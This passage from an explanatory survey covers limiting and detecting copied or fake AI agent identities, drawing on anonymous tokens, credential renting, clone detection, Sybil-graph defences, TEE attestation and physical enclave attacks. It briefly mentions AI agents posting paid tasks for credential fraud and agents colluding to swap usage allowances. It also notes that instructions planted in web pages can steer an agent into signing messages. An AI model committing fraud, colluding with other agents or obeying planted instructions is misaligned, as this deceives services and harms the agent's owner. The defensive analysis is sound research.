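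Currently, the scheme doesn't even limit how many tokens a person can get. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet generates, and the current specification lets users delete a pseudonym and get another. Mallory can therefore get another *k* tokens each time she shows her wallet. A person may also have several wallets. The EU still requires pseudonyms that users can't multiply in this way, but its current design doesn't provide them.

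Even a finished version would exclude residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device. The state could also stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking the identity data, although tokens already issued would work until the period ended. If the state runs the issuer, it learns who collects tokens and how often, but not which sites they visit. An issuer that compares records with a site could still guess that someone who collected tokens at 14:05 was the visitor who arrived at 14:06. Browsers can reduce this risk by collecting tokens well ahead of time. Network addresses can also link visits, unless people use Tor.

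### Renting out an identity

Even a perfect issuer could not control what people do with their credentials. Idena, a blockchain project, verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. The test worked as intended, in that real people passed it, but members split into hidden pools, according to a study by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman that Porcelli cites. "Puppeteers" ran most of these pools, and members received at most a payment for handing over their keys. In May 2022, 23 entities controlled about 40% or more of the accounts.

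Prices for this kind of help seem to be low. By 2010, people were selling solutions to website puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand. Porcelli also cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for human workers. Some of the tasks involved credential fraud or getting past authentication, and the median price was $25. A credential that someone could use for months might cost more than a single task. But Mallory needs only ten votes besides her own to beat ten honest agents in the restaurant vote, and if she could borrow them for $25 each, she would spend $250 to win the $1,000 prize.

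Anonymity makes lending credentials safer for the lender. A registry can hold known owners liable, but a service that accepts anonymous credentials can't find the lender unless the borrower exceeds the limit. It also can't reject a token for being borrowed, because in Porcelli's scheme a rented token looks the same as one that Alice gave to her own assistant.

Per-site limits also leave agents with allowances they don't need. Rescorla and Barnes point out that two agents that visit different sites can collude so that both exceed their limits. If one needs only a news archive and the other only a map service, they can swap unused allowances, and each gets double the limit on the site it uses.

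A low limit at least restricts how much access a person can lend or sell. If each person gets one appearance per site in each period, someone who gives theirs up can't use that site until the next period. That would bother a regular reader, but not someone who doesn't use the site.

### Raising the price of lending

A designer can discourage lending by making the credential's secret also control something valuable. Anyone who borrows Alice's dispenser receives *sk*, so if *sk* also controls her savings, she will lend the dispenser only to someone she trusts. A deposit in a system with rate-limiting nullifiers has the same effect, because the borrower learns *a* and can claim the money.

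This works only if the lender has to hand over the secret. Alice could keep it and answer the service's challenges for Mallory, much as a group can share a signing key that stays on one server. With Privacy Pass, she could sell the tokens, which contain no secret of hers.

Kretzler and Li address this in *No Honor Among Crooks*, which they presented at a security conference in 2026. Porcelli explains that in their scheme a seller who helps a buyer redeem a token risks losing the secret to that buyer. The seller can't safely offer even a single use, because the buyer may turn on them. Suppose the price is *c*, the secret is worth *V* to a thief, and a buyer betrays the seller with probability *β*. Selling is worthwhile if

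*c* > *β* · *V*

If one buyer in ten would betray the seller and the secret protects $1,000, the seller's expected loss is $100, so the seller should refuse an offer of $25. The same offer would be profitable if the secret protected only $100, because the expected loss would be $10.

The deterrent is weakest for the people most likely to sell. Someone with no savings has little money to secure with the secret, and a puppeteer who recruits strangers can make sure that they secure nothing with it. Regular buyers may also avoid betraying sellers to protect their reputation. A buyer might use a trusted execution environment to convince the seller that its software can't steal the secret, if this can block the scheme's betrayal step.

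Agents create a further problem because Alice has good reasons to give her credential to her own agent. If she also has to hand over a secret that protects her savings, malware on the agent's machine can steal both. The risk that deters her from dishonestly lending the credential therefore also applies when she legitimately delegates it to her agent. Porcelli notes that betrayable tokens aren't part of Privacy Pass, and that adapting them to the Clear Human Web would require new cryptography in the wallet.

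### A coin that an agent can pass on

It would be safer to give the agent a secret that can do only one job. Mittal and Thakkar (2026) construct such a secret, a digital coin, in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*. Alice withdraws a coin from her bank that is valid for one payment of up to $50 to a named merchant this week, and gives it to her agent. The agent can pass it to a helper with a cap of $20 by signing a certificate that adds the lower cap and a new key for the helper. The merchant checks the whole chain of certificates and applies the last one. The helper can't restore the $50 cap by leaving out its own certificate, because it would then have to sign the payment with the agent's key, which it never received.

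The merchant can't always tell whether somebody has already spent the coin elsewhere, so the coin relies on tracing. It contains four secret numbers, *u*, *s*, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The merchant and the payer derive a challenge *d* from the details of the payment, and the payer answers with

*r*₁ = *u* · *s* · *d* + *a*₁

*r*₂ = *s* · *d* + *a*₂

These are again two straight lines. A second payment has a different challenge *d*′ and answers *r*₁′ and *r*₂′, and the bank can compute

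*u* = (*r*₁ − *r*₁′) / (*r*₂ − *r*₂′)

For example, let *u* = 7, *s* = 2, *a*₁ = 3 and *a*₂ = 4. A challenge of 2 gives the answers 31 and 8, and a challenge of 5 gives 73 and 14. The bank divides 73 − 31 = 42 by 14 − 8 = 6 and gets *u* = 7. It recorded a value derived from *u* when Alice withdrew the coin, so it can look up her account.

Suppose Mallory steals the coin from the agent and makes ten copies, and the merchant has ten outlets that don't share records. The copies could spend $50 at each outlet, or $500 in all, before the bank compared the deposits. The bank would then trace the coin to Alice, however many agents had passed it on. Mittal and Thakkar prove that nobody can frame an account holder who neither delegated a coin nor spent it twice. Alice delegated hers, so the proof doesn't cover her. But Mallory gets only that coin, and learns nothing about Alice's other coins or her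 account key.

| Design | Limit | Result of exceeding it | Anonymous within the limit? | What the owner can give an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-tokens | *n* uses per period | Reveals the owner's public key | Yes | The whole dispenser |
| Rate-limiting nullifier | A fixed number of messages per period | Reveals the member's secret | Yes | The whole secret |
| Privacy Pass tokens | The number of tokens issued | The service refuses the repeated token | Yes | Any number of tokens |
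| MoLE credential | A balance that the moderator adjusts | The moderator refuses the request | Yes | The whole credential |
| Purpose-limited coin | One payment | Reveals the account that withdrew it | No | A coin with a lower cap, fewer outlets or less time |
| Purpose-limited coin, anonymous variant | One payment | Reveals the account that withdrew it | Yes | No safe delegation |

The ordinary purpose-limited coin isn't anonymous because the bank sees it at withdrawal and can recognise it when the merchant deposits it. In the anonymous variant, the bank signs the coin blindly, so it has no record of which coin went to whom. Tracing then has to reveal a permanent number that belongs to Alice's account, and anyone who could spend the coin on her behalf would learn that number. Mittal and Thakkar therefore removed delegation from the variant, so Alice has to choose between hiding her purchases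 from her bank and letting her agent pass on a smaller payment. They leave open whether a coin can offer both.

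## Detecting copies and common control

Usage limits restrict what Mallory's copies can do, but Alice would also like to know that the copies exist so that she can replace her keys. A forum, by contrast, needs to find out whether fifty names belong to one person. The two tasks need different methods because copies of alice-calendar share a key and may sign conflicting statements once their records diverge, while fifty new names have fifty keys and need not sign anything that conflicts.

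### Catching a sensor in two places

Engineers encountered the copying problem in sensor networks, where hundreds or thousands of cheap devices take measurements over a wide area and pass messages by radio. Anyone who picks up a device can read its keys and load them onto others. Parno, Perrig and Gligor (2005), in *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks*, looked for a way to detect such copies without a central authority. They assumed that the attacker can only clone existing identities, not create new ones.

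A central base station makes copies easy to detect. Every device reports its neighbours' positions, and the station looks for one identity in two places. This catches every copy if the reports arrive, but fails if the attacker takes over the station. Having neighbours vote on suspicious devices misses copies that are far apart, because no neighbour sees both.

Parno and colleagues instead use random witnesses:

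1. Each device broadcasts a signed claim that contains its identity and its location.
2. Its neighbours check the signature, and check that the location is plausible given the range of their radios.
3. Some of the neighbours, chosen at random, forward the claim to random devices elsewhere, which store it as witnesses.
4. A witness that receives two different locations for one identity sends both claims to the whole network. Every device can verify the signatures for itself and stop communicating with that identity.

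The attacker can't capture the witnesses in advance because nobody knows who they will be. The number of witnesses follows from the birthday paradox, the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. Suppose there are *n* devices and each location gets *w* witnesses. Each witness for one location has a chance of *w*/*n* of also being a witness for the other, so the expected overlap is *w*²/*n*. This equals one when *w* = √*n*. If one identity claims *L* locations, the probability of catching it is at least

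1 − e^(−(*w*²/*n*) · *L*(*L* − 1)/2)

where *L*(*L* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of locations. With 10,000 devices and 100 witnesses per location, this is 63% for an original and one copy, and 95% for an original and two copies. With ten copies there are 55 pairs, and the attacker has practically no chance of escaping.

Each device then must store about 100 claims, enough to fill 91% of the memory of a common sensor at the time. Parno and colleagues also designed a less demanding version, in which every device that relays a claim keeps a copy of it. These copies form lines across the network, and a device where two lines cross can detect the conflict. In simulations, five lines from each location gave a 95% chance of a crossing.

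| Method | Messages in the whole network grow with | Claims stored per device grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Tell every device | *n*² | Number of neighbours |
| Random witnesses | *n*² | √*n* |
| Crossing lines | *n*√*n* | √*n* |

All these methods depend on a device staying in roughly the same place during each round of checks. Software agents have no fixed location. Alice's phone changes networks as she travels, and a company may move an agent between data centres several times a day. Agents also have no neighbours within radio range to check their claims, so Mallory's copy could give the location of Alice's laptop.

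Even when both reported locations are true, finding an identity in two places proves theft only if it is supposed to be in one. An alarm would be useless if it flagged every company that runs many instances under one name. SAGA and MAGIQ avoid this problem by registering one device per name, but nothing ties the keys to that device. An agent's own records are a better place to look for contradictions.

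### Two copies that both say 8

A security key is a small device that signs a message whenever its owner logs in to a website. Under W3C's *Web Authentication* standard, the message can include a counter that rises with each login. The website stores the latest value. If the next value isn't higher, somebody may have cloned the key, but the key may also be faulty or two logins may have arrived out of order.

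Suppose alice-calendar logs in to Carol's booking site in this way, and the counter is at 7 when Mallory copies the agent. Both agents will present 8 next. Mallory's copy logs in first, so the site accepts and stores its 8. When Alice's own agent then presents 8, the site can detect the repeat but can't tell which login came from the copy. If it refuses the second one, it shuts out Alice after letting Mallory in.

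Refusing a single login also achieves very little. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) says that the user will assume a temporary glitch and try again. Alice's agent would then present 9 and succeed. The counter helps only if the site locks the account and investigates. The sites that ImperialViolet had seen checking counters all treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and ImperialViolet had never heard of a counter catching an attack. Counters are also becoming rarer. Passkeys that synchronise between a person's devices don't use them, because all the devices would have to agree on the current value.

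Secure messaging apps have more state to compare, because many use Signal's "double ratchet", which mixes a fresh secret into the keys whenever one person replies to the other. A copy that misses an exchange should no longer have the right keys, so a thief who copied a phone once should lose access soon afterwards.

In *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging*, Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues (2020) cloned one user's device in each of ten messaging apps. They let the original exchange ten messages with a contact, then took it offline and switched on the clone. In WhatsApp, Viber, Facebook's Secret Conversations, Wickr, Threema and Telegram X, the clone continued the conversation and neither side saw an error. Signal and Wire blocked the messages but gave only vague explanations, Olvid blocked one direction, and Skype ended the conversation. No app indicated that a clone might exist. The tests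 used versions from around 2019, so the apps may behave differently now.

Cremers and colleagues think the apps were tolerating lost state. People lose their phones and reinstall the app, and an old phone may send a message but fail to record it. An app that blocked the conversation each time state was lost would lose users.

They therefore propose adding to each message a counter and an authentication code made with a key derived from the current session. The recipient raises an alarm if the code is wrong or the counter is lower than the last one, but accepts an equal value, which may come from a phone that lost its record of the last message it sent. They used an automated prover to show that the alarm sounds only if somebody has cloned the sender. The proof assumes that messages arrive in order and that a thief uses the app normally. The counter and code add about 36 bytes to each message.

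This rule treats the two 8s differently from the rule for login keys. The table assumes that the counter stood at 7 and that nobody acts on the first alarm.

| Message received | Login-key rule | Messaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory's copy sends 8 | Accept | Accept |
| Alice's agent sends 8 | Alarm | Accept as a possible repeat |
| Alice's agent sends 9 | Accept | Accept |
| Alice's agent sends 10 | Accept | Accept |
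| Mallory's copy sends 9 | Alarm | Alarm |

The messaging rule catches Mallory later but produces fewer false alarms. If her copy sends a message right after the theft, the recipient may mistake it for a repeat, and Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can go undetected until the two sides refresh their keys. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) modifies Signal to catch a more ambitious attacker, who uses a client's copied secrets to intercept and alter its conversations. The change again added very little overhead.

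Agents seem likely to cause more false alarms than phones do. If an operator restores alice-calendar from yesterday's backup, the counter falls back by a day's messages and both rules raise an alarm. If thieves copied one agent in 1,000 each year, operators restored one in 20 from a backup, and each event caused one alarm, about 98% of the alarms would be false. Operators could avoid most of these by making a restored agent start new sessions, which reset the counters. But Mallory's copy could do the same, so the registry would need Alice to confirm each restart.

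### When a one-time key signs twice

MAGIQ's agents already have something much like a counter, because each XMSS signature includes the number of the one-time key that made it. Suppose alice-calendar has used its keys up to number 7 when Mallory copies it. Mallory's copy then uses key 8 to open a session with Carol's agent, and the original uses key 8 to open one with Bob's. Together, the two signatures prove that somebody copied or rolled back the agent's state.

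But Bob and Carol each have only one of the signatures, and MAGIQ has no step in which recipients compare them. Each could send the key number and signature to the registry. They could also use random witnesses, with the key number in place of a location. Among a million agents, the same 63% chance of detection would require 1,000 witnesses per signature, so sending one message to the registry would take far fewer messages.

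A repeated XMSS key is more urgent than a repeated login counter because it also weakens the signature. Each one-time key consists of several hash chains. To sign a digit *d* from 0 to 15, the agent hashes a secret starting value *d* times and reveals the result. The recipient hashes it another 15 − *d* times and checks that the result matches the chain's public end value. Anyone who sees the value for 5 can hash it again to get the value for 6. To stop forgers from raising digits this way, the agent also signs a check number that falls as the digits rise.

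Consider a toy version with two digits and a check number equal to 30 minus their sum, signed on a longer chain of 30 steps. The two copies sign different messages with key 8:

| Message | First digit | Second digit | Check number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by Alice's agent | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Signed by Mallory's copy | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Forged from the two signatures | 6 | 4 | 20 |

With only the first signature, a forger can sign messages whose digits are at least 5 and 9 and whose check number is at least 16. Only the original message meets all three conditions. With both signatures, the forger can start from the lower value on each chain, so the digits need only be at least 5 and 2. The message (6, 4) now qualifies, although neither copy signed it.

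With MAGIQ's settings, a message has 64 digits and three check digits. By a rough calculation, about one random message in ten billion would be suitable based on its 64 digits alone, and the check digits make suitable messages rarer. A modern graphics processor can compute billions of hashes a second, so a forger could probably find a suitable message by varying the wording of a harmful one. The registry should therefore withdraw the agent's key as soon as it detects a repeat, even if the cause turns out to be a restored backup.

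Mallory can avoid repeats by starting with the last one-time key and working backwards. If the registry collected every key number, it would detect an agent's jump from 8 to over 65,000. Bob probably wouldn't, because he sees only the sessions that involve his own agent and expects gaps.

### Copies that never disagree

Suppose Mallory's malware stays on Alice's laptop and supplies each copy of her agent with the next counter value, the next one-time key and the current session key before every message. Alice's own agent draws from the same supply. Bob's agent receives messages numbered 8, 9 and 10 in order, all with valid signatures.

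Copies that share every update behave as one agent, so a defender finds no conflict in login counters, messages, XMSS keys or the double-use tags on e-tokens. Cremers and colleagues note that nobody can detect a clone that only stores what it stole and sends nothing.

Staying synchronised limits how fast Mallory's copies can send messages. If each request to the laptop takes a tenth of a second and the copies have to take turns, they can send at most ten messages a second in total, however many there are. Mallory also needs continuing access to the laptop, which gives Alice more time to find the malware. Detecting copies by their diverging state is therefore most useful against a thief who copied the agent once and then lost access. It doesn't help against an owner who deliberately runs synchronised copies, since she controls all of them.

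### Counting links to honest people

Mallory's fifty new names don't share any state that could diverge, but they may have few connections to honest people. Yu, Kaminsky and Gibbons used this in SybilGuard, which they first presented in 2006. It works on a social network in which each link represents real trust between two people. Mallory can create any number of names and link them to each other, but she can link one to Bob only if she persuades him. The links between her names and honest members are called attack edges.

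SybilGuard works in three steps:

1. Each member makes a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. Anything that arrives over a particular link always leaves by the same link.
2. Each member traces a route through these tables and registers a public key with the members along it. The length of the route is roughly √*n* · log *n*, where *n* is the number of honest members.
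3. Bob accepts a newcomer if the newcomer's route crosses his own and the member at the crossing has the newcomer's key on record.

Two honest routes usually cross, for the same reason that two location claims reach the same witness, the birthday paradox. Mallory's routes can reach Bob's only over an attack edge. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that enter over the same edge follow the same path and differ only in how far along it they get. If routes have length *l*, there are fewer than *l* different ways to enter over one edge, and each has room for one key. Mallory therefore gets fewer than *l* names accepted per attack edge, however many she creates.

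With a million honest members, that still allows about 2,000 false names per attack edge. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to about ten by replacing the one long route with many short ones.

| With a million honest members | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False names accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges before the guarantee fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
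| Attack edges needed for false names to outnumber honest members | 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

The per-edge limit grows with √*n* · log *n* in SybilGuard but only with log *n* in SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can do much better, because each must admit at least a constant number of false names per attack edge.

Both systems need a network without isolated communities, so that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. The assumption that there are few attack edges is weaker, because fake accounts on some social networks have formed many links with honest users. Even ten names per edge can be too many for a small vote. If the restaurant prize were open to a large network but only ten honest agents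 voted, Mallory could win with two attack edges.

It is also unclear what should count as a link between agents. Replies on a forum are a poor choice because an agent may answer anyone. In data from Moltbook, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 142,899 pairs in which only one agent had responded to the other and 3,083 in which both had, so only about 2% of pairs were mutual. SAGA's contact rules are better evidence of trust because a human owner writes them. But one rule can admit every agent at a company, and each name Mallory registers there would then get its own link. Linking owners instead of agents would be safer, but that again requires a registry that records who the owners are.

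### Judging agents by their behaviour

Most newer methods analyse accounts' behaviour as well as their connections. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) lists successors to SybilGuard that combine network data with data on users' behaviour or consider how readily users refuse an attacker's requests.

*Agents in the Wild* looked for hidden operators on Moltbook with four signals: identical posts under different names, activity at the same times, names that differ only in a number, and agents that reply to themselves. For timing, it divided the day into ten-minute windows and compared the sets of windows, *A* and *B*, in which two agents posted:

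*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two agents were each active in 20 windows and shared 10 of them, *J* is 10/30, or 0.33. This method found 160 pairs with correlated activity.

The largest group it identified was 136 names that posted the same text 2,411 times. One operator may well have run them all, but the text was a command for creating units of the cryptocurrency CLAW. Independent agents creating CLAW would probably have had to post the same command, so identical text is weaker evidence of common control here than it would be in restaurant reviews. Timing can also conflict with other evidence, as it did for the four accounts that Li attributed to one person.

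Cryptocurrency projects face a similar problem when they give free tokens to early users and one person collects them through hundreds of wallets. Investigators can often connect the wallets by following the money, unless the owner has passed it through an exchange. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) compares what the wallets do instead. It turns each wallet's history into a sequence of symbols and measures how much two sequences have in common with the normalised compression distance. In its standard form, this is

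*D*(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

where *C* is the size of a sequence after compression and *xy* is the two joined together. Suppose two histories compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If one script produced both, the joined file might compress to 130 bytes, because the second history mostly repeats the first, and the distance is 30/120, or 0.25. If they have little in common, the joined file might take 215 bytes, and the distance is 0.96.

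The method treats similar wallets as candidates for investigation, not as proven Sybils. It also has to distinguish Sybils from honest trading bots, which are just as repetitive. A detector might learn only which contracts a known group of Sybils had used, so the evaluation controls for contracts that reveal which wallets are Sybils.

A ranking system can try to make false names less profitable without identifying them. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated groups of five to ten agents that called one another to appear popular. A ranking based only on usage gave these groups the most weight, and one that also included competence, cost and risk gave them much less. But the simulated Sybils were slightly slower and riskier than the average agent, which made them easier to demote than copies of a good agent would be.

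### Why honest agents look alike

The error rates of these methods are hard to measure because the true operators of most Moltbook accounts are unknown. *MoltGraph* (2026) provides a dataset of the site's interactions over time for developing detectors, but interaction records don't show who controlled the accounts. A detector would need a very low false-positive rate because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Luo and colleagues counted about 21,000 posting agents, which makes roughly 220 million pairs. A test that wrongly linked one pair in 1.4 million would produce about 160 false pairs, as many as the timing signal produced in total.

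Errors on that scale are likely because a detector can easily mistake common software for a common operator. Alice and Bob may have independently chosen the same model, so their agents favour the same phrases and use their tools in the same order. They may also have installed the same instruction files, which tell both agents to check the forum at the same intervals. An unusual phrase that two agents share may show only that both run on the same model, whereas in two people's writing it would suggest that one copied the other.

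Unlike most honest owners, Mallory has a reason to make her agents look different. She can easily give each of her names its own model, writing style and schedule. The company that hosts a model has better evidence than the forum because it can see which account pays for each agent's requests. However, Mallory can open several accounts or run models on her own machines.

The consequences of an error depend on what the forum does with a match. If it only asks the suspected agents' owners for further proof of identity, honest people lose some time to a false match. Merging similar agents into one vote is riskier. Suppose eight of the ten honest agents in the restaurant vote run on the same model and the detector merges them. The honest side falls from ten votes to three, and Mallory can win with four names, each running on a different model.

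## Keys held in hardware

Mallory can copy an ordinary key without leaving a trace, so the copies can be detected only once they start to act. Special hardware can prevent the copying. If alice-calendar's signing key sits in a chip that never releases it, Mallory can copy every file on Alice's laptop but still can't sign from her own server.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that generates key pairs, keeps the secret keys inside and signs on request. The agent runs outside the chip, where malware can interfere with it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the agent as well, because the processor isolates and encrypts the memory the agent uses. Intel's SGX does this for a single program in an "enclave". Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits an agent with many tools.

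Both kinds of hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what software is running.

### How Alice's agent proves what it is

Suppose alice-calendar runs in a TDX virtual machine, and Bob's agent wants an attestation before it shares his diary. The exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. Bob's agent sends a fresh random number *N*.
2. The processor already has a measurement *M* of the virtual machine, which is a hash of the software it started with. Each program that loads later changes a running hash:

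   *M*′ = *H*(*M*, *H*(program))

   Software can add to this record but can't erase anything from it.
3. Alice's agent generates a key pair inside the virtual machine. It asks the processor for a report that contains the measurements and *H*(*N*, *pk*), where *pk* is the new public key.
4. A "quoting enclave" on the same machine receives the report. As Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains, it checks that the report came from this machine and then signs it with an attestation key *ak*:

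   *q* = Sign(*ak*; *M*′, *H*(*N*, *pk*))

5. Bob's agent checks Intel's certificate for the attestation key, compares *M*′ with the hash of a program it trusts, and recomputes *H*(*N*, *pk*).

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old attestation. Including *pk* links the key to the attested program, so Bob's agent can rely on later signatures without repeating the exchange. But Bob's agent needs the correct value of *M*′ in advance, and that value changes whenever Alice updates her agent.

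### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A successful attestation supports some claims about alice-calendar much better than others:

| Claim | Does the attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| The key is on this chip | Yes, if the program never exports the key and nobody has broken the chip |
| This code is running | Yes, under the same condition about the chip |
| Only one instance is running | No |
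| Only this agent is using the key | No |

Suppose Mallory's malware controls the laptop's operating system and starts alice-calendar twice. Both instances run the same code on the same chip, so they have the same measurement. Both pass because the key's location and the program's hash are what Bob expects, even though two instances are running.

Even if only one instance is running, Mallory's other programs could send it messages to sign, without moving the key or changing the code. The agent could refuse requests that don't come from Alice, but malware on her laptop can fake her keyboard input. Instructions planted in a web page could have a similar effect, because the measurement covers the agent's program but not what the agent reads afterwards.

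The hardware that Otsuka and colleagues consider necessary for uniqueness is therefore not enough by itself.

### When the wrong chip answers

A certificate for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) proves that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in, as Parno (2008) pointed out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. A verifier who is mistaken about which chip they are dealing with can therefore be wrong about where the key is held.

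Suppose Alice suspects that her laptop has malware and uses her phone to request an attestation from it. The malware forwards the phone's random number to a clean computer that Mallory owns. That computer's TPM returns a genuine certificate and measurements showing clean software, so the phone reports that Alice's laptop is safe. Parno called this a cuckoo attack. Anything Alice then encrypts for what she believes is her laptop's TPM is actually encrypted for Mallory's, and TPMs aren't designed to withstand someone who can take them apart.

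Parno expressed the problem in formal logic and derived the contradiction that Alice's laptop is both trusted and untrusted. The contradiction came from the faulty assumption that a chip is in a computer whenever the computer reports that it is.

Disconnecting the laptop from the internet doesn't solve this, because Mallory can extract her TPM's key beforehand and build it into the malware. Timing the reply doesn't help either, because TPMs took at least half a second to sign. Light can circle the earth about four times in half a second, so a distant chip's answer wouldn't be noticeably late. Alice needs a trustworthy way to learn her own chip's public key, such as a barcode on the laptop's case or a special port that connects directly to the chip. Parno found drawbacks in every option and left the problem open.

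Bob never sees the laptop, so he depends even more on somebody else's record. A registry could store the chip's public key when Alice registers and reject answers from any other chip. This works if the laptop is free of malware when she registers; otherwise, the malware could register Mallory's chip instead. An employer is in a better position because it can record a device's identifier before handing it over. Intel describes a scheme in which a company links each identifier to an employee and lets that employee connect only from the approved device.

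### Two enclaves with the same key

To keep its name after a restart, alice-calendar must store its key. SGX lets an enclave "seal" data by encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from its own secrets and the enclave's identity. The sealed file can't be opened on Mallory's server, but any enclave running the same program on Alice's laptop can open it, and SGX doesn't limit how many can run at once.

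Briongos, Soriente and colleagues (2023), in *No Forking Way*, examined 72 applications built on SGX and found that 14, about 20%, were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven of the 14 had no protection against an attacker who presents different users with different versions of the system. The other three used a trusted counter, which can only go up, to stop an attacker from restoring old data, but this did not prevent cloning. Seven of the 14 stored no data between restarts, so there was nothing old to restore, but an attacker could still run two copies at the same time.

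The survey covers published designs from two curated lists, so the 20% isn't an estimate for SGX software in general. Nine of the 14 encrypted databases and similar stores were vulnerable. An attacker could send some users to one copy and the rest to another, so neither group saw the other's updates. One copy of alice-calendar could promise Bob Thursday at three while another promised Carol the same time.

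*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler harm to privacy services. If 100 people send searches through one enclave, each is hidden among 100. If the operator secretly runs ten copies of the enclave and splits the people evenly among them, each is hidden among only ten.

A trusted counter can fail because two copies share it. BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, had a weakness that let an attacker swap one stored record for another. Other researchers had proposed labelling each record with a counter value. For *No Forking Way*, Briongos and colleagues implemented this fix and defeated it by pausing one copy at the right moment:

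| Step | Copy A | Copy B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives record 1 | Receives record 2 | 7 |
| 1 | Raises the counter, then pauses | | 8 |
| 2 | | Raises the counter | 9 |
| 3 | Reads 9 | Reads 9 | 9 |
| 4 | Seals record 1 with the label 9 | Seals record 2 with the label 9 | 9 |

When somebody later asks for record 9, the attacker can supply either version of it. The counter never went backwards, so it worked as designed. Raising and reading the counter in a single step would probably have stopped this attack, but not one that divides users between two running copies.

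Briongos and colleagues propose a remedy, CloneBuster, which lets an enclave look for copies of itself. The enclave fills certain parts of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, with its own data and then repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read. A second copy uses the same parts of the cache and pushes the first copy's data out, which makes the reads slower. In tests, CloneBuster achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed copies and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of up to 0.999. It slowed applications by at most 4% and added about 800 lines of code.

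CloneBuster detects copies only on the same machine. That is enough for a sealed key, which can't be opened on another machine, but not for a key that Alice's setup service sends to any enclave that passes attestation. Another program can cause a false alarm by filling the same parts of the cache. Briongos and colleagues don't count this as a weakness, since a malicious operating system could shut the enclave down anyway.

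### Old state and single instances

Mallory can also exploit sealed data without running a second copy. Suppose alice-calendar has a $100 budget and seals the remaining balance after each purchase. When the balance reaches zero, malware shuts the agent down and replaces the sealed file with last week's, which shows $100. The agent accepts the old file because it is genuine.

A trusted counter prevents this rollback if the agent raises the counter before each save and includes the new value in the file. The agent refuses any file whose value is out of date. But if the laptop loses power after the agent raises the counter and before it saves the file, the newest file is one step behind the counter. The agent can't distinguish this from an attack, so it refuses to start. It also refuses an older backup that the user restores for a legitimate reason.

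Such counters are also scarce. Briongos and colleagues report that SGX applications in the cloud have no hardware counters. Proof of Luck, one design in their survey, prevents a second copy from running by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for other applications.

Another solution is to keep the counters on other machines. In a system called ROTE, enclaves on several hosts keep counters for one another. But an attacker could clone the whole group during setup, so ROTE needs a trusted administrator then. A later system, Narrator, uses a blockchain instead.

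Agents that already depend on a registry could use it for this purpose. Suppose the registry admits only one live instance of alice-calendar at a time. When the agent starts, it generates a new key, which it never stores, and attests to it. The registry signs a lease on that key for a time *T*, and other agents refuse messages without a current lease. A second instance has a different key, and the registry won't give it a lease until the first lease expires. SGX's memory protection stops Mallory from copying the running enclave together with its new key.

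This arrangement would establish that only one instance can act under the name, which attestation alone can't do. But it makes the agent less reliable:

| Length of lease | Longest wait after the laptop fails | Registry outage that every agent can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | None, if some agents are about to renew |
| 1 hour, renewed after 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 1 day, renewed after 12 hours | 1 day | 12 hours |

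Alice also can't run the agent on her phone and laptop at the same time under one name. Mallory's instance may get the lease first, but Alice would then be locked out and know that something was wrong.

### Physical attacks on the processor

All these defences assume that nobody can extract secrets from the processor. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this assumption: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit the fact that current memory encryption always produces the same output for the same data at the same address.

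The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks can each recover keys that Intel machines use for attestation, with equipment that costs less than about $1,000. With such a key, Mallory can sign a report that names any program and any public key, even if no enclave is running. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on the security of blockchain networks, the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network and obtain a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

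Intel and AMD both treat such physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for not planning any mitigations. The exclusion is awkward because a cloud provider has physical access to its own machines, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can keep the provider from seeing its customers' computations.

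Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. Intel's older consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but the company discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind attestation from an older AMD server chip.

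How much physical attacks matter for agents depends on who the attacker is. If Mallory is a thief who can reach Alice's laptop only over the internet, she can't attach anything to its memory, so holding the key in hardware still protects it well. But if Mallory owns the machine and wants to run fifty copies of an agent registered as one, she has all the physical access she needs.

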